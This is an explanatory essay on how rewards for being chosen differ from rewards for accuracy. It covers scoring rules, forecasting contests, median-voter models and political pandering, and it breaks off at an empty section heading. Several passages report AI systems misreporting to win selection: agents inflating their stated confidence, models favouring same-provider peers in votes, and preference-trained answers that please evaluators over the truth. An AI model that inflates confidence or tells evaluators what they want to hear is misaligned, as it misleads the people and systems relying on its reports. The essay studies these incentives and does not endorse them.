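# Being chosen by evaluators and peers as an objective, and the strategic behavior it produces

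## What does it mean to be rewarded for being chosen?

People and machines often gain by being chosen. A politician takes office by winning the most votes, a consultancy earns its fee if the client picks its bid, and developers train chatbots to produce the answers that users prefer. A selection objective is a reward that depends only on whether or how often others choose an agent. An accuracy objective instead rewards an agent for how close its report comes to the truth. The two objectives often favor the same report, since most people would rather have good advice than bad. When they favor different reports, an agent that wants to be chosen has a reason to report something other than what it believes.

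A candidate is an agent, human or AI, that stands to gain from being chosen. An evaluator is whoever chooses, such as a voter, a judge, a user, a language model or another candidate. A selection rule turns the evaluators' judgments into a choice, for instance by majority vote, highest score or lottery. Candidates often hold a private signal, which is information about the truth that other agents do not see. Predictions about what candidates will do usually describe an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

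Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study forecasters who "only care about being selected" and so maximise their probability of winning. This assumption is fairly close to practice. Payment by accuracy is rare outside laboratories, they note, and most forecasters compete for a rank or a prize. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

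### One forecast, two rewards

Suppose an adviser has studied the radar and believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The evaluator has not seen the radar and believes the chance is 30%.

Under an accuracy objective, the adviser should report 0.7. A common way to make that so is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Given what the adviser believes, a report of 0.7 has an expected loss of

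0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and a report of 0.3 has an expected loss of

0.7 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.37.

In general, if the adviser believes the probability is 0.7, a report of q has an expected penalty of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the weather, which the adviser can't reduce. The rest is the added penalty for reporting something other than 0.7. A payment for probability reports is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the agent reports their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Infinitely many rules qualify, and they can disagree about who is more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues show that if the true probability is 0.7, the Brier score ranks a report of 0.51 above one of 0.9, while the spherical score, another proper rule, ranks 0.9 higher.

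Now suppose the evaluator chooses the report nearest its own belief, which is 0.3. If a rival adviser reports 0.5, our adviser loses by honestly reporting 0.7 but can win with any report between 0.1 and 0.5. If both advisers care only about being picked, and the evaluator breaks ties by tossing a coin, then both reporting 0.3 is an equilibrium, because an adviser who alone changes its report goes from an even chance of being picked to no chance. The evaluator then hears only its own belief and learns nothing about what was on the radar.

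An evaluator may have reasons other than vanity for choosing the report nearest its own belief. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), a paper on combining experts' opinions, assumes that experts prefer opinions close to their own and uses proper scoring rules to examine whether that assumption is sound. The rain example suggests why it might be. If the evaluator is sure of its 30% and will bear the Brier loss of whichever report it adopts, its expected loss from adopting report q is 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is smallest for the nearest report. The evaluator makes its mistake before choosing, by treating its own belief as settled and not considering what the adviser might have seen.

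### What separates being chosen from being right

The evaluator's prior belief is one of three gaps between the objectives, and the rain example turns on it alone.

Another is the evaluator's limited ability to check. Most evaluators choose before the truth is known, and some could never establish it, so they go by what they can see. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a language model, then asked people to vote between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. That preference is partly reasonable, since a longer answer may well be more complete, and the researchers think voters preferred complete and detailed answers, but a candidate can also make an answer longer without adding anything true.

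The evaluator may also have a stake in the result. A party member, for example, may vote for a weaker candidate from the faction they favor. In *Agent Island* (2026), Murphy found a similar pattern among language models after running 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which the models vote one another out. In the final vote, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from the company that made them than models from other companies were. The votes don't show whether this is loyalty or whether models with similar training simply find the same pitches convincing.

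### When the two objectives agree

If the evaluator also believed 70%, the honest report would win, but that agreement would be luck. A forecasting competition closes all three gaps without relying on luck, because the organiser waits to see the weather, scores every report against it and has no interest in who wins.

Even then, honesty may not be the best strategy, because a single prize rewards beating the others rather than scoring well. Suppose the rival reports 0.8 and the best score wins. Our adviser's honest report of 0.7 wins only if it stays dry, a 30% chance, while a report of 0.85 wins if it rains, a 70% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case.

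Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters, and with scores running from 0 to 1 (one minus the squared error will do), each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises with a proper score, so the same forecast maximises both. Against the rival at 0.8, the adviser expects to win 50.5% of the time with an honest 0.7 and 49.4% with 0.85. But the lottery in this example is close to a coin toss, and among 100 forecasters even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time. For independent events, the same researchers therefore propose one lottery per event, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries.

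Under the original guarantee, picking a near-best forecaster out of 100 could take about a million events, according to Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. They tighten that guarantee, then improve on it with a rule under which the chance of winning changes gradually with the scores. Under this rule, reporting something far from one's true belief is always a losing strategy. With n forecasters, the number of events needed to find one within ε of the best grows only as log(n)/ε², the same rate as if everyone were honest. Rewarding forecasters for being selected can therefore come very close to rewarding accuracy, provided that the truth eventually becomes known and there are enough questions to score. Elections and chatbot conversations seldom meet either condition.

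### Who does the choosing

How large the gaps are depends a good deal on who the evaluator is.

| Arrangement | Example | What the evaluator stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | A client choosing a consultancy, or a user choosing between two answers | The use of whatever it picks |
| Peers who do not compete | Players already out of the game in Agent Island, who pick the winner | No prize, though old loyalties may matter |
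| Peers who compete | Players still in the game, who vote each round to remove one of their number | A better chance of winning, if a strong rival goes |
| Evaluators who are themselves scored | Reviewers whose pay depends on the quality of their reviews | A reward for the judgment itself |

An agent can move from one row to another. Each Agent Island game starts with seven players, and five rounds of voting remove five of them. The five eliminated players then choose between the remaining two, so the same model votes first as a rival and later as something closer to a juror.

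The distinction between outside evaluators and competing peers matters most for checking which candidate is best. Helping an outside evaluator see this should help the best candidate, but helping a competing peer see it may hurt that candidate, because the strongest rival is the one most worth removing. Scoring evaluators can give them a reason to judge well. If the truth eventually becomes known, a proper scoring rule can do this for evaluators as it does for forecasters. If it doesn't, peer prediction scores each report by how well it helps predict other people's reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) uses strictly proper scoring rules for this too.

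### How an AI system comes to compete for choices

Preference training is the most direct route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, less a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (The researchers' own method pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.)

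To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a positive strength. If answer A has strength a and answer B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b).

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, preference training treats the strength as the exponential of the reward score, a = exp(r_A), which turns the formula into

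P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Whether an answer is true affects its score only by influencing people's choices. If people reliably prefer a false answer to a true one, the false answer gets the higher score.

Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore rank answers without measuring whether any of them is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters can become harder to satisfy without a matching change in which model they prefer. They studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and looked only at models that never changed. In fourteen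 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Developers can also train for accuracy, but rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce honest confidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence q with each answer, and subtracted the Brier loss of q from the reward for being correct. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. On a set of questions that required combining several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success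 fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% under the plain reward. This training needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for much of what people ask chatbots.

Public leaderboards make being chosen an objective for the developer as well as the model. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley–Terry strengths to its votes and reports them on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Buyers use such rankings to choose models, which gives developers a reason to climb them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. In the second stage of RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its own model and told it to use them to train a better one.

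The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to more than two candidates. The chance that a candidate comes first is its strength divided by the sum of all the candidates' strengths. To get a full ranking, remove the winner and repeat the draw among the rest. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes models of this family as pervasive in the later stages of language model training. Murphy used one to rank the players in Agent Island, where the top three models had estimated strengths of 5.64, 3.10 and 2.86. In a contest among just those three, the leader would win with probability 5.64 / 11.60, or about 49%. If it won, the second model would beat the third with probability 3.10 / 5.96, or 52%.

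The model assumes that the odds between two candidates stay the same whoever the other candidates are. Murphy's own result on providers is evidence against this assumption, since a finalist's chances seem to depend partly on who is voting.

The routing of work among AI agents is a newer case. When several agents offer contributions to a task, a coordinating program may pass on only those from the agents that report the most confidence, so agents can compete for selection by reporting more confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked language models how confident they were in contributions they had already made, under different stated payoffs. When the payoff was for being selected, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking again neutrally. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the rise to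 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that should have missed the cutoff still passed it because of the confidence they reported.

Overstating confidence by d lowers an agent's expected payoff by d² times the weight on the Brier score, while getting over the cutoff adds a fixed benefit. With a weight of 1 and a benefit of 0.04, any agent less than 0.2 short of the cutoff gains by exaggerating. A heavier weight shrinks this range but doesn't eliminate it. In theory, the platform can eliminate it by deducting the value of being selected from the payoff, which leaves only the score. When Zhou and colleagues did this and gave the models a tool showing the expected payoff of each possible report, the average gap between report and belief fell from 0.325 to 0.007. However, the platform has to know what selection is worth to the agent, and it cannot deduct a benefit that comes from somewhere else.

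## Where do candidates stand when winning is all that counts?

In the rain example, two advisers who wanted to be picked both reported what the evaluator already believed. In an election, the evaluators are voters who want different things, so no candidate can match them all. The Hotelling–Downs model is the standard account of which voters candidates try to match. The economist Harold Hotelling described it in 1929, mainly to explain where competing shops locate, and Anthony Downs applied it at length to political parties in 1957.

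In the model, each policy is a point on a line, for instance from low to high public spending. Each voter has an ideal point on the line and votes for the nearest candidate. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, also assumes that the candidates know where the ideal points lie and choose their positions at the same time. Each candidate prefers winning to a tie and a tie to losing, and doesn't care which policy results.

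### Why two candidates meet at the median

Suppose seven voters have ideal points at 0, 10, 20, 40, 70, 80 and 100. The median is 40, with three voters on each side. If one candidate stands at 40 and the other at 60, the voters at 0, 10, 20 and 40 are closer to the first candidate and the other three are closer to the second, so the candidate at 40 wins by four votes to three. If the rival moved to 41, the same three voters would choose him and he would still lose.

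Osborne's proof that both candidates end up at the median takes four steps, here applied to the seven voters.

1. A candidate at 40 beats a rival anywhere else. If the rival stands to the right, the median voter and the three voters to the left are all closer to 40, which makes four of seven. The same holds in reverse if the rival stands to the left.
2. In equilibrium nobody loses, because a losing candidate could copy the winner's position and tie. The candidates must therefore tie.
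3. They can't tie with just one of them at 40, since that candidate would win. If they tie with both away from 40, either could move to 40 and win outright, so this is no equilibrium.
4. That leaves both at 40. They tie there, and a candidate who alone moves away loses. This is the only equilibrium.

Only the order of the voters matters here. If the voter at 100 moved to 1,000, the candidates would stay where they are. Osborne also finds that the result holds if the candidates choose in turn, or if voters vote strategically, since with only two candidates a voter never gains by voting for the one they like less.

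### Two claims under one name

"Median voter theorem" can refer to either of two claims. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if positions lie on one line and each voter's satisfaction falls steadily on either side of an ideal point, the median voter's ideal point beats any other position in a majority vote between the two. A position that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. Downs claimed that candidates who want to win will adopt the median voter's position.

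Black's theorem can hold even if candidates don't converge as Downs predicted. If two candidates stand at 10 and 60 and never move, the one at 60 wins by four votes to three, because 60 is closer to the median voter. Evidence that politicians don't converge therefore counts against Downs's assumptions about candidates but not against Black's theorem.

### Dropping the assumptions

With three candidates at the median, one can gain by moving away. If all three stand at 40, each expects a third of the seven votes. A candidate who moves to 41 takes the three voters on the right, leaving the others with two votes each on average.

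Three candidates have no stable set of positions if each wants the largest possible share of a large electorate spread continuously along the line. A candidate alone at either end of the group gains votes by moving inward, so each end would need at least two candidates. With three candidates, that is possible only if all of them stand at the same point. Each then gets a third of the vote, but one who moves slightly toward the side with more voters gets about half or more.

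Osborne doubts that vote share is a sensible goal for politicians when there are more than two candidates. A leading candidate who moves toward one neighbor can gain votes and still lose the election, because the other neighbor gains more. But a different goal doesn't restore the equilibrium. Osborne shows that if candidates would rather stay out than run and lose, then for almost any distribution of voters there is no equilibrium in which each candidate simply picks a position.

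The threat of a third candidate can also keep two others apart. In a 1984 model by Thomas Palfrey, three parties seek votes, and two established parties choose their positions before a newcomer does. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the established parties stand at 1/4 and 3/4 and the newcomer enters at 1/2. The newcomer gets a quarter of the vote and the established parties get three eighths each.

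With a second issue, candidates no longer have a median position to adopt. Suppose three voters care about two issues, each measured from 0 to 100, and have ideal points at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (50, 100). A platform at (50, 30) loses two to one to (50, 0), which is closer to the first two voters. (50, 0) then loses to (90, 20), which is closer to the last two. But (90, 20) loses to (50, 30), so the three platforms form a cycle.

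Such cycles are typical. A median line is a line with no more than half the voters on either side. A platform that is not on a median line loses to the nearest point on that line, so an unbeaten platform must lie on every median line. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* notes that this requires an unlikely degree of symmetry among the voters. In the example, the triangle's three sides are all median lines, but no point lies on all three.

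Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters judge platforms by distance and every platform can be beaten by another, a series of majority votes can lead from any platform to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to other preferences in 1978. The McKelvey–Schofield theorem shows what someone who controls the order of votes could achieve, not where two competing candidates would stand, though it is sometimes taken to mean that anything can happen in an election. Osborne points out that a candidate still gains votes by moving toward a rival, even though there is no longer a position where both would stay.

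Uncertainty about voters can bring the resting place back. In probabilistic voting models, candidates know only how likely each voter is to choose them. In a simple version, a voter with ideal point v chooses candidate 1, who stands at x₁, over candidate 2, who stands at x₂, with probability

1/2 + k[(v − x₂)² − (v − x₁)²],

where k is small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. Adding this up over all voters gives candidate 1's expected votes. They are highest where the sum of squared distances from the voters to x₁ is smallest, which is at the voters' mean, wherever candidate 2 stands. Both candidates therefore still converge, but for the seven voters they now meet at 45.7 instead of 40. The same sum works with two issues, and puts both candidates at (50, 33) in the triangle.

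Squaring the distances produces the mean, because it gives remote voters extra weight. Osborne describes a model by John Ledyard in which voting is a burden and people stay home if the candidates hardly differ. There too the candidates meet at the mean if voters' losses grow with the square of distance, and at the median if losses grow in proportion to distance. An awkward implication of the model is that nobody votes once the candidates are identical.

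Donald Wittman and Randall Calvert studied candidates who care about policy rather than winning for its own sake. That difference alone changes little. If both candidates know the median voter's position and their own ideal policies lie on opposite sides of it, each would rather win with a compromise than lose to the other's program, so both move to the median.

They stay apart if they are also unsure where the median voter is. Say one wants a policy of 0 and the other 100, each loses one unit of utility for every point between the policy enacted and the one they want, and both think the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70. If the first stands at x₁ and the second at x₂, the first wins with probability ((x₁ + x₂)/2 − 30)/40, and chooses x₁ to maximise that probability times x₂ − x₁, the gain from winning rather than losing. In equilibrium they stand at 30 and 70. Moving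 inward would raise a candidate's chance of winning, but would commit them to a policy they like less. If better polling narrowed the range to 45–55, they would stand at 45 and 55. In this example, the distance between the candidates equals the width of the range.

Convergence also depends on binding promises. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that a winner who cares about policy and can't be held to a platform will do what they prefer. Voters who foresee this ignore the platforms, so the candidates have no reason to move toward each other. Repeated elections can restore some compromise, because voters may punish a broken promise at the next election.

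### Elections in the laboratory

Experimenters can impose the model's assumptions and test whether people find the equilibrium. People mostly do, according to Palfrey's survey *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014). In 1982 McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook had pairs of subjects compete over two issues for the votes of five automated voters, whose ideal points were arranged so that a Condorcet winner existed. The subjects played ten elections, and more than half of the outcomes in the last five were exactly at the Condorcet winner. When the experimenters removed the Condorcet winner, candidates still gathered in a central area, which is some evidence against using the chaos theorem to predict what candidates will do.

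Charles Plott made the task harder by using 19 to 41 human voters and not telling the candidates where those voters' ideal points were. Candidates could revise their platforms, ask voters about possible moves and watch straw polls. The winner earned $10 and the loser $1. Seven of ten two-candidate elections ended exactly at the Condorcet winner, and the other three ended very close to it. With three candidates, three of ten ended exactly there and the rest close by. Adding a third candidate made outcomes somewhat less precise, but the candidates still didn't scatter, although the simple theory offers little reason to expect three candidates to settle.

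In the most demanding version, voters saw after each term only what the incumbent's policy had paid them, then decided whether to keep the incumbent. They didn't know the policy, or even that policies were positions on a line. Candidates still moved approximately to the median over sessions of 30 to 45 terms. When the experimenters shifted the median after the 21st term without telling the candidates, the candidates followed it after a short lag.

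Palfrey also reports an experiment he ran with Enriqueta Aragones in which one candidate had an advantage. Each candidate chose left, center or right, and the favored candidate won whenever the median voter was indifferent. The theory predicts that the favored candidate will choose the center more often, because the weaker one can win only by taking a different position. In every treatment, subjects' choices followed this pattern and varied as predicted with the probability that the median voter was at the center.

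These experiments are good evidence that competition can lead people to the median without anyone working out the theory. They are weaker evidence about politicians, because the experimenters paid most candidates only for winning and carried out the winning platform.

### Do politicians move?

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) uses the US House of Representatives to test whether voters affect policy, by pulling candidates toward the center, or merely elect it, by choosing between candidates whose positions are already fixed. The test required changes in a party's electoral strength that were unrelated to a district's politics. Very close elections provide these, because the winner is close to random but has an incumbent's advantage in the next election. If voters affect policy, then after a narrow Democratic win the Democrat can take more liberal positions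 in the next election and the Republican has to move left, so whoever wins should vote further to the left.

The sample was 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won 48–52% of the vote. The researchers measured representatives' voting records using the 0-to-100 scores given by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. After the next election, representatives scored 21.2 points higher in districts a Democrat had narrowly won than in districts a Republican had narrowly won. A narrow win raised the party's probability of winning the next election by 0.48, and Democrats scored 47.6 points above Republicans from comparable districts. Multiplying the two gives 22.8 points, the difference expected just because a Democrat was more likely to hold the seat. This accounts for the whole difference, since the remainder, about −1.6, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

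The 47.6-point gap alone rules out full convergence, and the lack of a remainder suggests that general elections did not produce even partial convergence. Results were similar for other measures of representatives' votes and for each period taken separately. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button, 2018) reached the same result with newer statistical methods and data up to 2012.

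Lee and colleagues take each candidate's own views as given, so their result doesn't rule out that voters may still shape policy earlier, for example in primaries. A result near zero could also, in principle, hide two effects that cancel, because an incumbent's advantage could push candidates in more than one direction. In the Aragones–Palfrey model, the stronger candidate moves toward the center and the weaker one moves away from it, which is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues look for.

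In their campaign language, however, US House candidates do move toward the center after the primary. *Keep Your Enemies Closer* (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2023) collected 9,000 websites of House candidates and the manifestos of 57,000 candidates in French elections, and placed each text on a left–right scale by its choice of words. Between the primary and the general election, Democrats moved toward the center by 0.33 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.42.

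To check that candidates were responding to their opponents, Di Tella and colleagues looked at French races in which second and third place in the first round were nearly tied, so that chance largely decided whom the leader would face in the runoff. Leaders moved 0.46 standard deviations closer in ideology to the opponent who qualified than to the one who just missed out. The US data showed no such effect for ideology. The American Economic Association's *Moving toward the center* (2025), a summary of the published paper, links this to polarization. The researchers also give a simpler explanation. A Republican usually stands to the right of both possible Democratic opponents, so a move toward one is equally a move toward the other, and the test can't detect it.

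The two studies use different methods and cover partly different countries and years, but their findings are compatible. Candidates adjust what they say during campaigns, but representatives' votes in office show little sign of the same pressure. This is what we would expect from Alesina's argument if campaign promises are only weakly binding.

### What convergence is worth

When two candidates converge on the median, voters get a policy that a majority prefers to any alternative. This policy also minimizes the total distance between voters and policy. For the seven voters, that total is 220 at 40 and 240 at 60. Whether the median is the best policy depends on how strongly people feel. If their losses grow with the square of distance, the mean is better.

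The model takes what voters want as given, but people often want a policy because of what they believe it will do. Suppose the line measures spending on flood defenses and all seven voters underestimate the risk of a flood. If they knew the true risk, each would want 20 points more, which would put the median at 60. Today, a candidate at 60 loses four votes to three against a candidate at 40. Even if both candidates know the true risk, they will meet at 40, because voters in this model infer nothing from where better-informed candidates stand.

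Experience can sometimes make up for what voters don't know. The voters who saw only their own payoffs knew nothing about policy, yet they drew candidates to the position that served the median voter, because after every term they learned exactly what the incumbent had done for them. With flood defenses, voters may wait decades for such feedback, and until a flood comes, the candidate who spends too little on them looks like the better choice.

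## When does a candidate tell evaluators what they already believe?

In the Hotelling–Downs model, voters learn nothing from the positions candidates take, but real voters often treat a decision as evidence about the person who made it. This gives an incumbent a reason to make whichever decision will look best.

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election against an opponent who made an issue of Communist influence in the state. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Only seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for the University of California's faculty. According to the political economist Kenneth Shotts, as reported in Snyder (2011), Warren's later writings show he knew the law went against the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But polls showed the public was frightened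 and wanted anti-Communist legislation.

Pandering means shifting a proposal or report away from one's own best estimate toward what evaluators already believe. Following public opinion is not always pandering, since an official with weak evidence may be right to trust the common view. Warren's case counts as pandering if Shotts is right that he chose the oath against his own judgment.

### Looking competent

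Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts published a model of this choice in 2001. In the model, the incumbent knows more about policy than voters do. Voters want to keep competent incumbents but can't observe competence, so they infer it from the policy the incumbent chooses and from the policy's outcome, if they learn it in time.

Suppose an incumbent must choose between policies A and B, and everyone initially believes A has a 0.6 probability of being right. Half of incumbents are competent and know which policy is right. The others have a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The challenger is competent with probability 0.5, and the incumbent cares only about re-election.

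If all incumbents honestly follow their information, the competent ones choose A 60% of the time and the others 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The probability that the incumbent is competent is then

after A: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54) ≈ 0.53

after B: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.46) ≈ 0.47.

A is more often the right policy, and competent incumbents are more often right, so choosing A makes an incumbent look slightly more competent. Voters who see only the policy will therefore keep an incumbent who chose A and replace one who chose B.

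Now take a less competent incumbent whose signal says B. B is right with probability 0.28 / 0.46, or about 0.61, so voters would be better off with B. Let q be the probability that they see the outcome before the vote. If they do, they keep an incumbent who was right and replace one who was wrong, since competent incumbents are never wrong. The incumbent's chance of re-election is

choosing A: (1 − q) + 0.39q

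choosing B: 0.61q

and A gives the better chance unless q is above about 0.82. A competent incumbent who knows that B is right compares 1 − q with q, and gains by choosing A only if q is below 0.5.

These calculations assume that voters expect honesty, but they won't if they know that pandering helps incumbents win. If all the less competent incumbents chose A, only competent ones would ever choose B, and voters would start to favor incumbents who chose B. For any q between 0 and 0.82, there is an equilibrium in which competent incumbents are honest and 13% of the less competent ones with a signal for B choose A anyway. With that much pandering, voters believe the incumbent is competent with probability 0.5 after either policy. Voters who haven't seen the outcome then have no preference about whom to elect, and they keep incumbents who chose A somewhat more often. Pandering does little harm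 in this example, lowering how often less competent incumbents are right from 70% to 68.7%.

The race also has to be close. The next table compares weaker and stronger challengers, assuming voters expect honesty and are equally likely to see the outcome of either policy.

| Challenger's chance of being competent | When voters keep the incumbent | Best choice for a less competent incumbent with a signal for B |
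|---|---|---|
| Below 0.47 | Unless proved wrong | B |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | After A, unless proved wrong; after B, only if proved right | A, if q is below 0.82 |
| 0.53 to 0.59 | Only if proved right | B |

Canes-Wrone and Shotts later studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the table, although approval ratings also depend on the positions a president has taken. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, finds a similar pattern in a model where the incumbent foresees a shock, such as a currency crisis, that voters can't distinguish from the effects of policy. The incumbent panders only if the shock is medium-sized, because a small one doesn't change the incentives enough and a large one decides the election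 by itself.

An incumbent who is behind may have a reason to choose the unpopular policy even when it is wrong. Suppose the challenger has a 55% chance of being competent, and voters see the outcome of the popular policy, A, 20% of the time and that of the unpopular policy, B, 80% of the time. A less competent incumbent whose signal favors A has a 16% chance of being proved right by choosing A and an 18% chance by choosing B. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts found that incumbents sometimes have this incentive, which Devdariani calls "fake leadership". The pressure to depart from the popular view can be stronger with two informed rivals, because voters may do best to elect whoever takes the more extreme position, as in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024).

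### Looking aligned

Voters may also be unsure whether an official shares their interests. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole assume that every official knows which of two policies is right for the public. With probability π an official is congruent, meaning that she wants the right policy, and otherwise she wants the other one. The public believes that the popular policy is right with probability p > 1/2. The official faces a vote after her first term and, if reelected, does as she likes in her second.

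An official's choice in her first term depends on how much she wants a second. Suppose getting her preferred policy now is worth 1 to her and staying in office is worth δ. If voters never see outcomes, they re-elect whoever chose the popular policy, so when δ is above 1, every official chooses it, regardless of what she knows or which policy she prefers.

Seeing outcomes changes this. Take a congruent official who knows that the unpopular policy is right. The popular policy gets her re-elected if voters don't learn the outcome, with probability 1 − q, and the right one gets her re-elected if they do, with probability q. She panders if

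δ(1 − 2q) > 1.

An official who dislikes the right policy loses 1 in payoff by choosing it but avoids exposure, which is worth δq to her. If δq is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which every official chooses the right policy. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering" because officials are trying to please voters who may know more by election day. It is close to the opposite of pandering to what voters believe now. With δ = 2, an equilibrium in which every official panders to current beliefs is possible only if q is below 0.25, while one in which every official chooses the right policy is possible if q is above 0.5.

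The table gives the expected number of right decisions over two terms if p = 0.6 and π = 0.7.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official who never faces a vote | 1.40 |
| An elected official with δ above 1, if voters never see outcomes | 1.30 |
| An elected official with δ below 1, if voters never see outcomes | 1.44 |
| An elected official with δq above 1, in the good equilibrium | 1.70 |

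In her first term, an official who always panders makes the decisions voters would make by referendum, and in her second she makes the decisions an unaccountable official would make. So the better of those two alternatives, used in both terms, is at least as good as electing her.

Pandering also makes knowledge less useful. Maskin and Tirole show that if officials must pay to find out which policy is right, they are less likely to do so when acting on the answer could lose them their jobs. They would rather pay for opinion polls. This is an argument for giving technical decisions to people who don't face re-election. But on a question as important as going to war, officials may care more about getting the policy they believe in than about staying in office.

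### Yes-men and other advisers

In both models, evaluators try to find out what kind of person the incumbent is. Canice Prendergast showed in 1993 that advisers can shift their reports toward an evaluator's opinion even when no one doubts their character. A manager who can't check a worker's research directly may judge it by comparing it with the manager's own findings. The worker then does best by reporting whatever he thinks the manager has found.

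Suppose a manager estimates sales of 100, and a worker's independent and equally reliable estimate is 60. The best estimate from both is 80. But if the worker has heard the manager's figure and his bonus depends on coming close to it, he will report 100. The firm could make the bonus smaller, but then he would have less reason to do the research. Prendergast changes the source of the pressure, which now comes from the method of evaluation. The worker also panders to one manager's private opinion, which he has to guess, instead of to a belief that everyone knows.

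Agreement may also worsen the evaluator's judgment. Park, Westphal and Stern argue in *Set up for a Fall* that flattery and agreement from colleagues can make chief executives overconfident in their judgment. Users who rate a language model's answers may similarly become overconfident if they prefer answers that agree with them.

In Stephen Morris's 2001 model of political correctness, an adviser wants the same thing as the evaluator, but the evaluator can't be sure of this because some advisers are biased. Suppose half of advisers are biased and always recommend cutting a program, and the rest honestly recommend whatever is right. Even if the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the program should be cut, hearing "cut it" lowers the probability that the adviser is unbiased from 50% to 44%. Hearing "keep it" raises that probability to 100%. An unbiased adviser who cares enough about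 being believed in future will therefore recommend keeping a program that should be cut. If all unbiased advisers do this, the evaluator learns nothing about the program from their advice.

Some researchers distinguish pandering from posturing, in which an adviser shifts their advice toward what evaluators expect a trustworthy person to say, which may not be what the evaluators themselves believe. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) gives the example of a politician who avoids a corporate tax cut, even when it is the right policy, for fear of looking corrupt. In the paper's model, civil servants with enough power to override politicians can remove this incentive, but voters don't want to give civil servants too much power because some of them may also be corrupt.

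"Pandering to Persuade" (2013), by Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, leaves out reputation. The adviser and the evaluator rank the available projects the same way, but the evaluator can also reject them all, and the adviser values that option less than the evaluator does.

Suppose a consultant is paid the value of whichever project the client adopts, and nothing if the client adopts neither. Adopting neither is worth 8 to the client. A familiar project is worth 5 or 10, and a novel one is worth 0, 6 or 9, with all combinations equally likely. The client knows this, but only the consultant knows the actual values. If the consultant always recommended the better project, the familiar one would be worth 8.75 on average when recommended and the novel one only 7.5, so the client would reject the novel one in favor of the 8.

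In equilibrium, when the novel project is worth 6 and the familiar one 5, the consultant recommends the familiar one half the time. The novel project is then worth 8 on average when the consultant recommends it, and the client accepts it five times out of six. The consultant therefore sometimes recommends the familiar project even though both of them would choose the novel one if the client had the same information. The need to get a recommendation accepted pushes the consultant toward whichever project looks better once recommended.

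### Judges who face the voters

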